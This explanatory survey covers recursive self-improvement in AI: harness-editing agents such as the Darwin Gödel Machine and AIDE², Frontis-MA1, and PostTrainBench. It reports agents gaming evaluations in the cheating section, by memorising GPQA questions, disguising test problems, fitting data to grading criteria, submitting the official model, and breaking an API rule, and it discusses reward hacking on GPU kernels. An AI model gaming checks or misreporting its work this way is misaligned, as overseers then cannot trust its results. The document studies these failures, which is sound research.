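# Automated ML engineering and automated AI research: what recursive self-improvement covers so far

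## What an AI system can change when it helps build another

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system improves the way people and machines build AI systems, and the improved system is then better at making the next improvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good published the classic argument for it in 1965. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes RSI as an abstract, futuristic idea that only recently began to look plausible. Language models now write code that goes into later language models, and they run and debug some of the experiments. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see this as the start of the feedback loop Good had in mind, while others see fairly mundane tools inside a workflow that people still direct.

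Which reading fits depends on which parts of a model AI systems change and how much of the work around each change they do. Understanding either requires some idea of how developers make a model.

### How developers build a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The *architecture* is the structure of that computation, including the number of layers and how the network attends to or stores earlier text. Most current models are based on the Transformer, whose central mechanism, attention, lets the model weigh each earlier token when it predicts the next one. The architecture does not set the values of the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers used in the computation. Training finds good values for them.

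Training needs data. Developers gather web pages, books, code and, increasingly, text from other models, then filter it and decide on the proportions. In *pretraining*, the first and usually largest training run, the model learns to predict this text. With θ for the weights and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens, the standard objective is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

which is small when the model gave a high probability to the tokens that actually came next. After each batch of text, a rule such as

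θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L. The number η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The objective and the update rule together make up the *learning algorithm*.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. *Post-training* then turns it into a useful assistant or agent. Developers show it example conversations, train it towards answers that people prefer, and reward it for solving tasks with checkable answers. A *foundation model* is a general-purpose model of this kind that many products build on. Throughout this process, developers evaluate variants on tests and keep those that score well, so whoever writes the tests strongly influences what the model becomes.

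Two kinds of software surround the model. Systems code makes training and everyday use run fast and reliably on thousands of chips, ideally without changing the mathematics. The *harness* consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control loop that turn a language model into an *agent*, which can repeatedly use tools to edit files, run code and act on the results.

The time and compute needed to try a change differ enormously between these parts. An agent can rewrite a prompt and see the effect within minutes, without changing the weights. A new post-training recipe needs a training run, though on a small model that may take only hours. A new architecture generally needs fresh pretraining, and an improvement found on a small model may not carry over to a much larger one, a problem known as *transfer across scale*. Automated search works best when trials are quick and need little compute,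 so we should expect more results about harnesses and post-training than about architectures, even if agents were equally good at all of them.

### What changes, and who does the work

People usually divide the work of building AI into engineering and research. *ML engineering* means implementing, running, debugging and optimising machine-learning work towards a goal someone else has set. *AI research* means forming and testing new ideas about how to build AI, including choosing the question and judging the results. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, participants thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than generating ideas.

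The terms "engineering" and "research" make it easy to confuse the object of the work (harness, systems code, data, post-training recipe, learning algorithm or architecture) with how people and machines divide the work. A reader might wrongly assume, for example, that work on harnesses must be engineering and work on architectures must be research.

Turing Post's *What is Recursive Self-Improvement?*, an explainer from an AI newsletter, lists the changes that an automated research system from the company Recursive made to the training of a small language model. The system changed three parts of the pipeline to improve one score. It changed compiler settings, which are systems code, and tweaked attention, which is part of the architecture. It also changed the learning algorithm through a schedule for weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly as training goes on, and through auxiliary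 losses, which are extra terms in the objective. Readers cannot tell from the list alone who chose the goal or had which idea.

For the division of labour, the most detailed public scheme is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, but its entries for computer scientists are too broad to track much of anything. Epoch AI instead compiled more than sixty tasks from the workflow of a leading AI company. They fall into six phases, which Envisioning lists as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Roughly, someone has to choose what is worth investigating, plan the experiment, write the code, carry out the training, interpret the results and tell colleagues. "Run" covers the watching and repair of training runs, the upkeep of large clusters of machines, and the reliability of the model that customers use.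 Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5:

| Rating | Who does the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | People; AI adds nothing |
| 1 | People, with AI as an occasional convenience for lookups or polishing |
| 2 | People drive and review everything; AI speeds up parts of the task |
| 3 | AI does large chunks under close direction; people make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4 | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; people supervise, correct and approve |
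| 5 | AI does the task from end to end, with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI itself calls the ratings quite subjective. A list of human tasks could also miss progress that future AI systems make in ways that look nothing like current human work. Even so, OpenAI has since used the taxonomy on its own research. Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by pretraining, post-training and inference (running a finished model), but decided against it partly because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, occur at several stages.

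An agent can change a model's architecture and still be doing something close to engineering. Neural architecture search, which is older than language-model agents, automatically tries out network designs, but within a space that people have specified, as Li (2026) notes. ASI-Evolve, a newer system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, searches over attention mechanisms as well as data and learning algorithms. Xu Weixian, one of ASI-Evolve's developers, says in New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* that humans always supply the experiment's initial purpose and core ideas. The agent then searches very quickly for a better score.

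DiscoPOP, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, shows the opposite combination, a new algorithm with an unchanged architecture. It performs preference optimisation, the post-training step that pushes a model towards answers people like. Turing Post reports that a language model wrote the algorithm, work that would certainly count as research if a doctoral student had done it. People still picked the problem, so in Epoch AI's terms the language model's work reached "design" but not "decide".

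The division of labour between people and AI can also change while the thing they work on stays the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people at the company wrote its code themselves from 2021 to 2023, then copied some of it from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files.

Researchers have begun to vary this division on purpose. *RSI-Env* (2026) tests agents that improve AI systems in three settings. In the Benchmark-Guided setting, the agent gets a named target and feedback on its score. In the Capability-Directed setting, it gets only a broad area of capability, and has to formulate a concrete problem and find its own evidence of progress. In the Open-General setting, it must also choose the direction. All three settings start from the same model, and the final gain is measured independently, using a measurement that plays no part in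 accepting updates along the way. Researchers can therefore test how well an agent formulates problems, whereas most experiments give it the problem.

### Settings and methods

A finer line runs through both the learning algorithm and the architecture. A *hyperparameter* is a number that either of them takes as given, such as the learning rate η or the number of layers. An agent that lowers η from 0.001 to 0.0003 has changed a setting, and the update rule is what it was. Suppose the agent instead adds weight decay to a rule that had none:

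θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ) − ηλθ

Adding a term that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step changes the algorithm and creates a new hyperparameter, λ, to tune. Similarly, adding a twelfth layer of the same kind changes a setting, while changing how the model stores earlier text creates a new architecture.

The line is blurrier than it looks, because the old rule is the new one with λ = 0. An agent that starts from code with a weight-decay option can make the identical change by editing one number. The distinction depends on whether the existing program could already express the change. If it could, some person has already had the idea and provided a setting for it. Any claim that an agent invented something therefore depends heavily on the starting code, and the benchmark AI4AI-Bench relies on the same distinction. The distinction doesn't rank changes by usefulness, since a well-chosen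 learning rate can easily help more than an original loss function.

### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that outdoes even the cleverest people at all kinds of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it stayed under their control.

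Good's conclusion depends on the improvement repeating. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the main formulations since Good, including the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's conclusion needs something like this thesis. Suppose the first round of improvement brings a gain g and each later gain is r times the one before. If r is 1 or more, the total gain grows without limit, which is an explosion. If r is below 1, the loop still exists, but the total gain levels off at g/(1 − r).

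Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in 2007 for a "seed AI" that understands and modifies itself. The image of one program rewriting its own code has persisted, but it is narrower than Good's idea. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good described a feedback process in technological development, which can involve agents, humans, automated evaluators and hardware together. The paper adds that growing AI participation does not by itself show that such a process is happening.

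Usage of the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) varies widely in 2026. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whom Cunningham quotes, apply it to a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and they write that "we are not there yet". Clark elsewhere calls this the maximalist version and contrasts it with a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the speedup compounds. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI sees "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, presumably in the prosaic sense. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), even the narrowest sense covers any improvement to the code or design of the next generation, including architectures and optimisers.

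These definitions cover three achievements that need different evidence. The simplest is a system getting better. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses an agent that raised the model Kimi K3 from 69 to 79 solved tasks out of 89 by changing its own harness. That is a real gain, but the report on it does not show whether the updated agent became better at finding its next change. A system can also help build its successor, for example by writing training code for it. But that code may be routine, and the successor may be stronger because of more data or more chips.

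Getting better at improving is the recursive part. Let J be a score, S a starting system, and U and U′ the procedure for improving systems before and after an update. An ordinary gain means that J(S′) > J(S), where S′ is the changed system. A better improver means that

J(U′(S)) > J(U(S))

for the same S and the same budget. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this comparison on common starting agents, together with a record of any search or evaluation process that stayed fixed outside the loop. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots, has a further test of whether the improved improver can go on to improve itself. By this standard many "self-improving" agents drop out. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSkill-Evolve*, call agents that rewrite their own skill files non-recursive when the procedure for rewriting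 never changes.

The depth of the change does not determine how strong the recursive self-improvement (RSI) is either. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in which neural architecture search counts only as "weak" RSI, because the search itself stays the same even if it produces a new architecture every day.

### A scale of autonomy, and a claim to test

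The best-known recent scale comes from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint of September 2026 by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* and *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* between them give its levels, which rise with what the system controls:

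1. Execution: the system carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed.
2. Strategy: it chooses how to upgrade itself.
3. Experience: it determines what new information or experience it needs.
4. Deployment: it adapts to changes after its release.
5. Inherited improvement: it keeps refining the methods of improvement themselves, and its successors inherit them.

The scale measures who does the work, so a system that picks its own prompts and one that picks its own attention mechanism could both sit at level 2. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, as Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* notes, and outside researchers had reservations. According to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, Peter Bentley of University College London objected that systems which improve through feedback have existed for decades in evolutionary computation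 and reinforcement learning. He considers it far harder to build an AI that does research on its own, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world. His objection is strongest at the bottom of the scale, where a fairly old optimisation program might qualify.

A common summary is that recursive self-improvement works on post-training and workflows but has not reached foundation models. Turing Post puts it almost in those words, and adds that current work is closer to automated ML engineering and automated AI research than to AI systems inventing new architectures on their own. This summary covers both what AI systems change and how they and people divide the work, and it could be wrong about one but right about the other. AI-made changes to architecture or pretraining that held up in a large released model would count against the part about foundation models.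 Recursive's attention tweaks are a step in that direction, though on a small model. A system that chose its own research questions would count against the part about engineering, but *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda.

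## Agents that improve other agents' tools and workflows

An edit to a harness needs no training run, and a harness is ordinary code, which language models write well. Some of the best-documented attempts at recursive self-improvement (RSI) therefore start there. They mostly follow the same loop:

1. An outer agent reads the code of an inner agent, along with its past scores or logs of its failures, and rewrites part of that code.
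2. The edited inner agent works through a set of test tasks.
3. A selection rule compares its score with those of earlier versions and decides whether to keep it.
4. The next round starts from a version that survived.

The language models in both agents keep the same weights, so if the inner agent solves more tasks after fifty rounds, it has better tools, prompts or memory, or it uses its budget better. The outer and inner agents can be one program that edits itself or two separate programs, which strongly affects whether the loop is recursive.

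### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a rewrite helps.

The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. In each iteration, an agent from an archive read the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. Every new version that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Versions with high scores and few offspring were the most likely to be chosen as parents, but any version could be chosen.

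After 80 iterations, the best version solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems from GitHub, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent made fairly ordinary changes, learning to view files by line, replace single strings, and make several attempts at a problem and pick the best one. The archive also helped, since two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored below their own parents.

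The 50% is somewhat inflated because SWE-bench scores also guided the search. Polyglot is a fairer test of the agent evolved on SWE-bench, because it wasn't used in that search. The agent scored 28.9% there, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting a research agent

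AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies the loop to agents that do AI research and development tasks. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, designed it to make self-deception harder. The inner agent receives a codebase and a metric, and proposes improved versions until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. It sees a public score while it works. Its grade, however, depends on private data:

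g(a) = (1/T) Σₜ rₜ(x̂ₜ)

Here x̂ₜ is the solution agent a submits for task t, rₜ is that solution's score on the private data, and T is the number of tasks. Weco keeps a rewrite only if it raises g above the previous best. The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, combinatorial programming puzzles and improving other agents' harnesses.

The outer agent could edit how the inner agent chooses which candidate to develop, writes its prompts, stores past attempts and selects which solution to submit. The models (Claude Opus 4.7 outside, Gemini 3 Flash inside), the budget for each task and the rule for accepting rewrites stayed fixed.

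The starting agent, AIDE₀, was a pared-down version of Weco's older research agent. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The rule accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, AIDE-human, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The private data made a difference, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade across the three runs had beaten the incumbent on the public score.

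The final agent, AIDE₈₅ (the number is the step that produced it), divides its effort between five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", whereas AIDE₀ always worked on its highest-scoring candidate. A bandit algorithm allocates the effort, balancing strategies that have done well against those the agent has hardly tried. Every five steps, AIDE₈₅ also continues its best solution under a different strategy. Its prompts contain a short summary instead of the whole history that AIDE₀ included, which shrinks them by a factor of 7 to 50, depending on the benchmark, and leaves money for more attempts.

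Some of the new code has no effect. AIDE₈₅ has a rule against picking solutions that scored high by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the later tests, it never changed which solution was picked.

The researchers then tested the agents on four held-out benchmarks, which had played no part in the run. ALE-Bench uses programming-contest puzzles, MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses research codebases. The least familiar task, from WeatherBench 2, was to improve a physics-based weather model. The table gives mean scores with one standard error, and higher is better.

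| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ (start) | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇ (midway) | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both evolved agents clearly beat AIDE₀, the stripped-down starting agent, on most of these benchmarks, so the loop did find general improvements. The evidence that it outperformed human engineers is more mixed. AIDE₈₅ is far ahead of AIDE-human on ALE-Bench, but AIDE-human was a weak baseline there because it did no better than AIDE₀. The two are level on FML-Bench, and AIDE₈₅'s lead on MLE-bench is about one standard error. Its lead on WeatherBench 2 is large but rests on one task with three runs per agent.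 The overall result is still impressive for eight days of automated work, but the "two years" comparison makes it sound more decisive than it is.

In tests on GPU kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic, Srikanth and colleagues found that the loop's later agents did less *reward hacking*. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, and a loop that selects for scores might be expected to encourage it. The agents optimised each kernel's speed in isolation, and the researchers then put the kernels into real training runs. A kernel that had looked more than 2% faster counted as a hack if it crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup. The rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅, and it was also 39% for AIDE-human.

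The fall from AIDE₀ is substantial, but there were only 38 combinations of kernel and training run, so the final gap between AIDE₈₅ and AIDE-human is about three combinations. The experiment also can't show which rewrites caused the fall. Selection on private scores is a plausible cause because it gives no credit for tricks that raise only the public score.

### Whether the improved agent improved faster

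Srikanth and colleagues call their loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. But AIDE-human did the editing for all eight days and was never updated. The main run therefore can't show recursion by the standard that an improved improver should get more out of the same starting agent on the same budget.

The researchers therefore ran a separate "ignition test". One arm used AIDE₄₇ as the outer agent, which improves the inner agent, while the other kept AIDE-human in that role. Both arms started with AIDE₄₇ as the inner agent, and each ran three times for 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 with AIDE-human. AIDE₄₇ reached its final range after roughly 20 steps, compared with 40 for AIDE-human, but with three runs per arm the researchers call the result inconclusive.

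AIDE₄₇ was roughly as good an improver as the agent that found it, and perhaps quicker. However, the test may not have been able to show much difference between them. The original run ended at 0.778, close to both arms, so 0.78 may be about the most this model can reach on this budget.

Weco's own levels of RSI reflect the same gap. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a company blog post about Weco's July announcement, Level 1 ("Net Positive") requires a sustained series of improvements that generalise, measured against a fair human baseline on a fixed budget. Level 2 ("Ignition") requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements than its predecessor. Weco claims only Level 1 and says it doesn't believe the current system is near an intelligence explosion.

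The Darwin Gödel Machine offers more encouraging evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a version in which the original agent did all the editing. That version's gains tapered off quickly, while the self-editing version kept improving, which suggests that better coding agents were also better editors. However, the original agent was deliberately minimal, so it was much easier to beat than AIDE-human. The two versions were also soon editing different agents, so the experiment doesn't isolate the editor's skill.

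Zhang and colleagues assume that a higher coding score means a greater ability to self-improve. The team behind a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, disputes this. The team found that high-scoring agents can have weak descendants and that less capable agents can have better ones, according to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision*. Their system therefore estimates how well all of an agent's descendants will do, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls clade-level metaproductivity. This gap between an agent's score and its descendants' performance could partly explain the ignition result. Weco's loop selected AIDE₄₇ for its average grade on three kinds of task, only one of which was improving other agents' harnesses. The grade did not measure how well an agent's descendants would do.

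The assumption is weaker still outside programming. An agent that gets better at programming plausibly writes better changes to its own code, but there is no obvious reason why getting better at judging scientific papers would help it do so. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes a system from Meta and several universities that puts the task-solving part and the self-modifying part in one editable program, so the agent can rewrite its own method of improvement. Its score at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an established fixed system. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored close to zero on such tasks without manual adjustment. These results suggest that letting an agent edit its method of improvement helps, though a final task score doesn't directly measure how well the agent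 improves itself.

### Frontis-MA1: training a model to do the improving

The model inside AIDE² had no special training for its role. Yang, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), from the company Frontis.AI, Tsinghua University and other institutions, trained a model for that role in *Frontis-MA1*. Their open system, OpenMLE, includes training tasks, a training method and a search harness. Human researchers ran the training, and the model's weights then stayed fixed while it worked.

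The main test is MLE-bench, which consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The agent receives a description and data, and has to prepare the data, choose and train a model, and submit predictions for examples whose answers it can't see. Comparing its score with the human leaderboard shows whether it would have won a bronze, silver or gold medal. Most experiments use the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite. Because the goal and the metric are given, the benchmark tests ML engineering in a fairly pure form.

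Frontis-MA1 builds solutions with four operators:

- Draft writes a new solution.
- Improve refines a working one.
- Debug repairs a broken one.
- Crossover combines two solutions into one.

In a competition to identify plants from their leaves, for example, the model debugged its first attempts and then built solutions that combined images with measurements of each leaf's shape and texture. Two Crossover steps merged the better solutions. The largest single gain came from a late Improve step that swapped in a stronger existing image network.

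Training began with 26,259 examples of good solutions and useful revisions, largely from stronger models. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model wrote programs, a sandbox ran them, and the scores determined the updates. Only the best program counts at the end of a search, so the training gives most of the credit to the best program in each group:

Aᵢ ≈ exp(βrᵢ) / mean(exp(βrⱼ) for j ≠ i) − 1

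Here rᵢ is the rescaled reward of program i, and Aᵢ is how strongly training pushes the model towards it. If three programs score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and β is 5, the best gets an A of about 6.4 and the other two get about −0.8 each. Training therefore pushes the model away from those two, even though they work.

Each MLE-bench Lite task had a limit of 12 hours on one consumer graphics card. In the table, AIRA-Evo is an earlier search harness, and Codex is OpenAI's general coding agent.

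| Model | Harness | Tasks with a medal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B (the base model) | OpenMLE-Evo | 39.4% |
| Frontis-MA1-35B | AIRA-Evo | 53.0% |
| Frontis-MA1-35B | OpenMLE-Evo | 60.6% |
| Frontis-MA1-35B | OpenMLE-Evo-Max | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 72.7% |

Training the model added 21 percentage points with the harness held constant, and a smaller companion model gained 18. The better harness added about 8 points to the same trained model. OpenMLE-Evo-Max added another 11, but it searches in parallel and uses lessons distilled from public competition material, so some of that gain comes from human competitors' earlier work. The lead over GPT-5.5 is small, equivalent to two medals in 66 attempts.

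The skills also carried over to a ten-task sample of NatureBench, a benchmark in which agents try to match published scientific results. Frontis-MA1 matched seven and its base model matched five, while Claude Opus 4.7 in a general coding harness matched all ten.

Yang and colleagues don't claim recursive self-improvement. Their agent builds leaf classifiers and bird detectors but does little to improve language models, and its search procedure stays largely fixed. They add that the system is better at optimising solutions than at judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

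### Whether a fixed model caps the gains

There is an obvious objection to all of this. If the weights never change, a better harness can only draw out what the model can already do. Zhang and colleagues concede the point for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Let J(h, m) be the score of harness h with model m on a given budget. The most that any harness search can reach is

C(m) = maxₕ J(h, m)

and once the search gets close to C(m), each round must bring less than the one before. Harness improvement alone therefore can't produce an intelligence explosion.

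The objection is correct, but it doesn't show how close current harnesses are to the ceiling, and on some tasks they are clearly far below it.

Srikanth and colleagues ran the old harness (AIDE₀) and the new one (AIDE₈₅) with three models on a larger budget. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with AIDE₈₅ scored 1858 ± 22, slightly above the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with AIDE₀, at 1796 ± 24. AIDE₀ did worse partly because of a defect that made 48 of its runs at this budget exceed the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in) and stop early. But on MLE-bench, Fable 5 did about equally well with either harness. A strong model may need less help there, or scores may already be close to the benchmark's maximum.

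The better reply to the objection is that each new model changes the performance ceiling, and harness improvements can carry over to the new model. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into their original agent, it solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks, no more than the older model had. In the evolved agent, it solved 59.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini gained less from the evolved harness, rising from 23.0% to 33.0%, so a harness's value depends heavily on the model it uses.

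This reply makes the loop depend on better models, which so far come from outside it. Agents can also change weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports an early case in which a model edited its own weights, though the best gain was 6.6 points and the gains didn't build on each other.

Even with a new model, the tests can still limit improvement. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) points out that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed evaluator can distinguish. To avoid this, the Cambridge researchers and their collaborators let the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. But this also makes progress harder to measure, because a rising score could come from a better agent or an easier test.

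## Tests of agents that post-train language models

Post-training changes a model's weights, so it can raise the limit that a fixed model places on harness improvements. It is much slower than improving a harness, however, because a single trial can take hours on a GPU. During 2026, several groups tested whether agents can carry out the whole process on their own, from finding the training data to submitting a finished model.

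### PostTrainBench

Most of these groups use the same test, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). It gives an agent a small base model, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a data-centre GPU. The agent gets no training code or data and can choose any method, but it must not train on the benchmark's test questions, alter the evaluation code or submit a different model. The test has 28 tasks, which pair each of four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, where the number before the B is billions of weights) with each of seven benchmarks.

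In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. The base model solved none of the 20 problems the agent tried it on. The agent found a public dataset of coding exercises, wrote a filter to remove benchmark problems, and began training on 203,178 examples. The training run timed out after nearly six hours, with 38% of the work done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, then found that the trained model wouldn't load because a configuration file was missing. It fetched the file, measured a score of 28.7%, and used the remaining time for another training run that reached 37.3%.

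The overall score averages each benchmark over the four base models and gives benchmark i a weight proportional to

wᵢ = 1 / (officialᵢ − baseᵢ)

Here baseᵢ is the score before post-training, and officialᵢ is the score of the developers' instruction-tuned versions. With these weights, closing the whole gap between them on any one benchmark adds the same amount, about 6.2 points. The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent of March 2026.

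| Benchmark | Base models (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | Official models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling functions) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy (health advice) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
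| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Post-training by Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' average score, but that was less than half the average of the official post-trained versions. About a third of the gain came from function calling.

Much of the improvement probably came from the format of the answers. GPQA is multiple choice, and the base models' 8.5% is far below the 25% that guessing would give, so they were often failing to produce a valid answer. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models averaged 18.1% without any training. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes a GPQA run in which the agent's first trained version of Gemma-3-4B just copied the instructions and scored zero on a sample. The agent then fixed the format of its training data, and the final model scored 30.1%, about the same as Google's official version. Rank and colleagues expect agents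 to reach roughly 30% overall mostly through fixes of this kind. They think getting closer to 50% will take *distillation* (training on a stronger model's outputs), reinforcement learning or new methods.

Agents beat the official models in three cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. An agent also brought SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same benchmark, compared with 84% for the official model. In another run, an agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 33% on GPQA, compared with 31%.

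### Cheating, and the scores since March

Rank and colleagues had a language model inspect each run's code and data for cheating, and gave any run it flagged the base model's score. An audit of the more recently added agents produced 23 flags for contamination, meaning that benchmark material had got into the training data. The methods varied in subtlety:

- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times so that the model would memorise them.
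- Opus 4.6 wrote test problems into a script as if they were synthetic examples. In one case it renamed the functions but kept their logic and test cases.
- Kimi K2.5 read HealthBench's grading criteria and wrote training data to match them.

Agents broke other rules too. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruction-tuned model instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after about two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's API, but it did so at about hour seven. By then, the rule had probably dropped out of its context window.

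Opus 4.6 scored highest and was flagged most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But the evidence for a general pattern is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags. The record of 89% on function calling also calls for some caution, because GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on that benchmark's test questions, which the public dataset labels "train". The record run presumably passed the judge, since a flagged run would have received the base score, but the judge can miss cheating.

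The problem persisted in newer models. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on three of the benchmarks. They went back to Opus 4.6 because the newer models either gave very different results from run to run or contaminated their training data.

PostTrainBench's maintainers released version 1.1 in July 2026 to make reward hacking harder. Version 1.2, from September, has rules for a judge that checks how agents use APIs. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists official version 1.1 scores of 27.2% for GPT-5.5, 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 32.0% for Kimi K3 and 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model, so the best score achievable today is probably higher. In Gao, Yu and colleagues' own tests, which used a weaker GPU but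 gave the agent extra guidance, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 36.4%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes an agent that beat earlier automated systems with all four base models. Agents have therefore passed the level that Rank and colleagues thought format fixes could reach, but are still well short of 51.1%.

### From one benchmark to a general assistant

It is easier to beat an official model on one benchmark than to produce a good general assistant. Let s_b(M) be the score of model M on benchmark b, and let B be the number of benchmarks. Then

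(1/B) Σ_b max_M s_b(M) ≥ max_M (1/B) Σ_b s_b(M)

The left side is the best average from training a separate specialist for each benchmark, and the right side is the best average for a single model. PostTrainBench puts agents on the left and official models on the right, because an agent can ruin a model's writing to improve its function calling without lowering its score. Official models also need abilities that none of the seven benchmarks measure, such as safe behaviour and conversation in many languages. But their developers have expert teams and thousands of GPU hours, compared with the agent's ten.

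An agent on PostTrainBench can also run the target benchmark any number of times while it works, so it can easily overfit to the test even without cheating.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) made the task harder in each of these respects. Its agents had to produce one model that was good at maths, logic, code, knowledge, instruction following and multi-step action. They could not call or download a stronger model as a teacher. They could see their scores on a development suite, but the researchers also kept a held-out suite that the agents didn't know existed. Each held-out task tested the same ability as a development task but used different material. For example, the code problems in the development suite came from 2024, and those in the held-out suite came from 2025.

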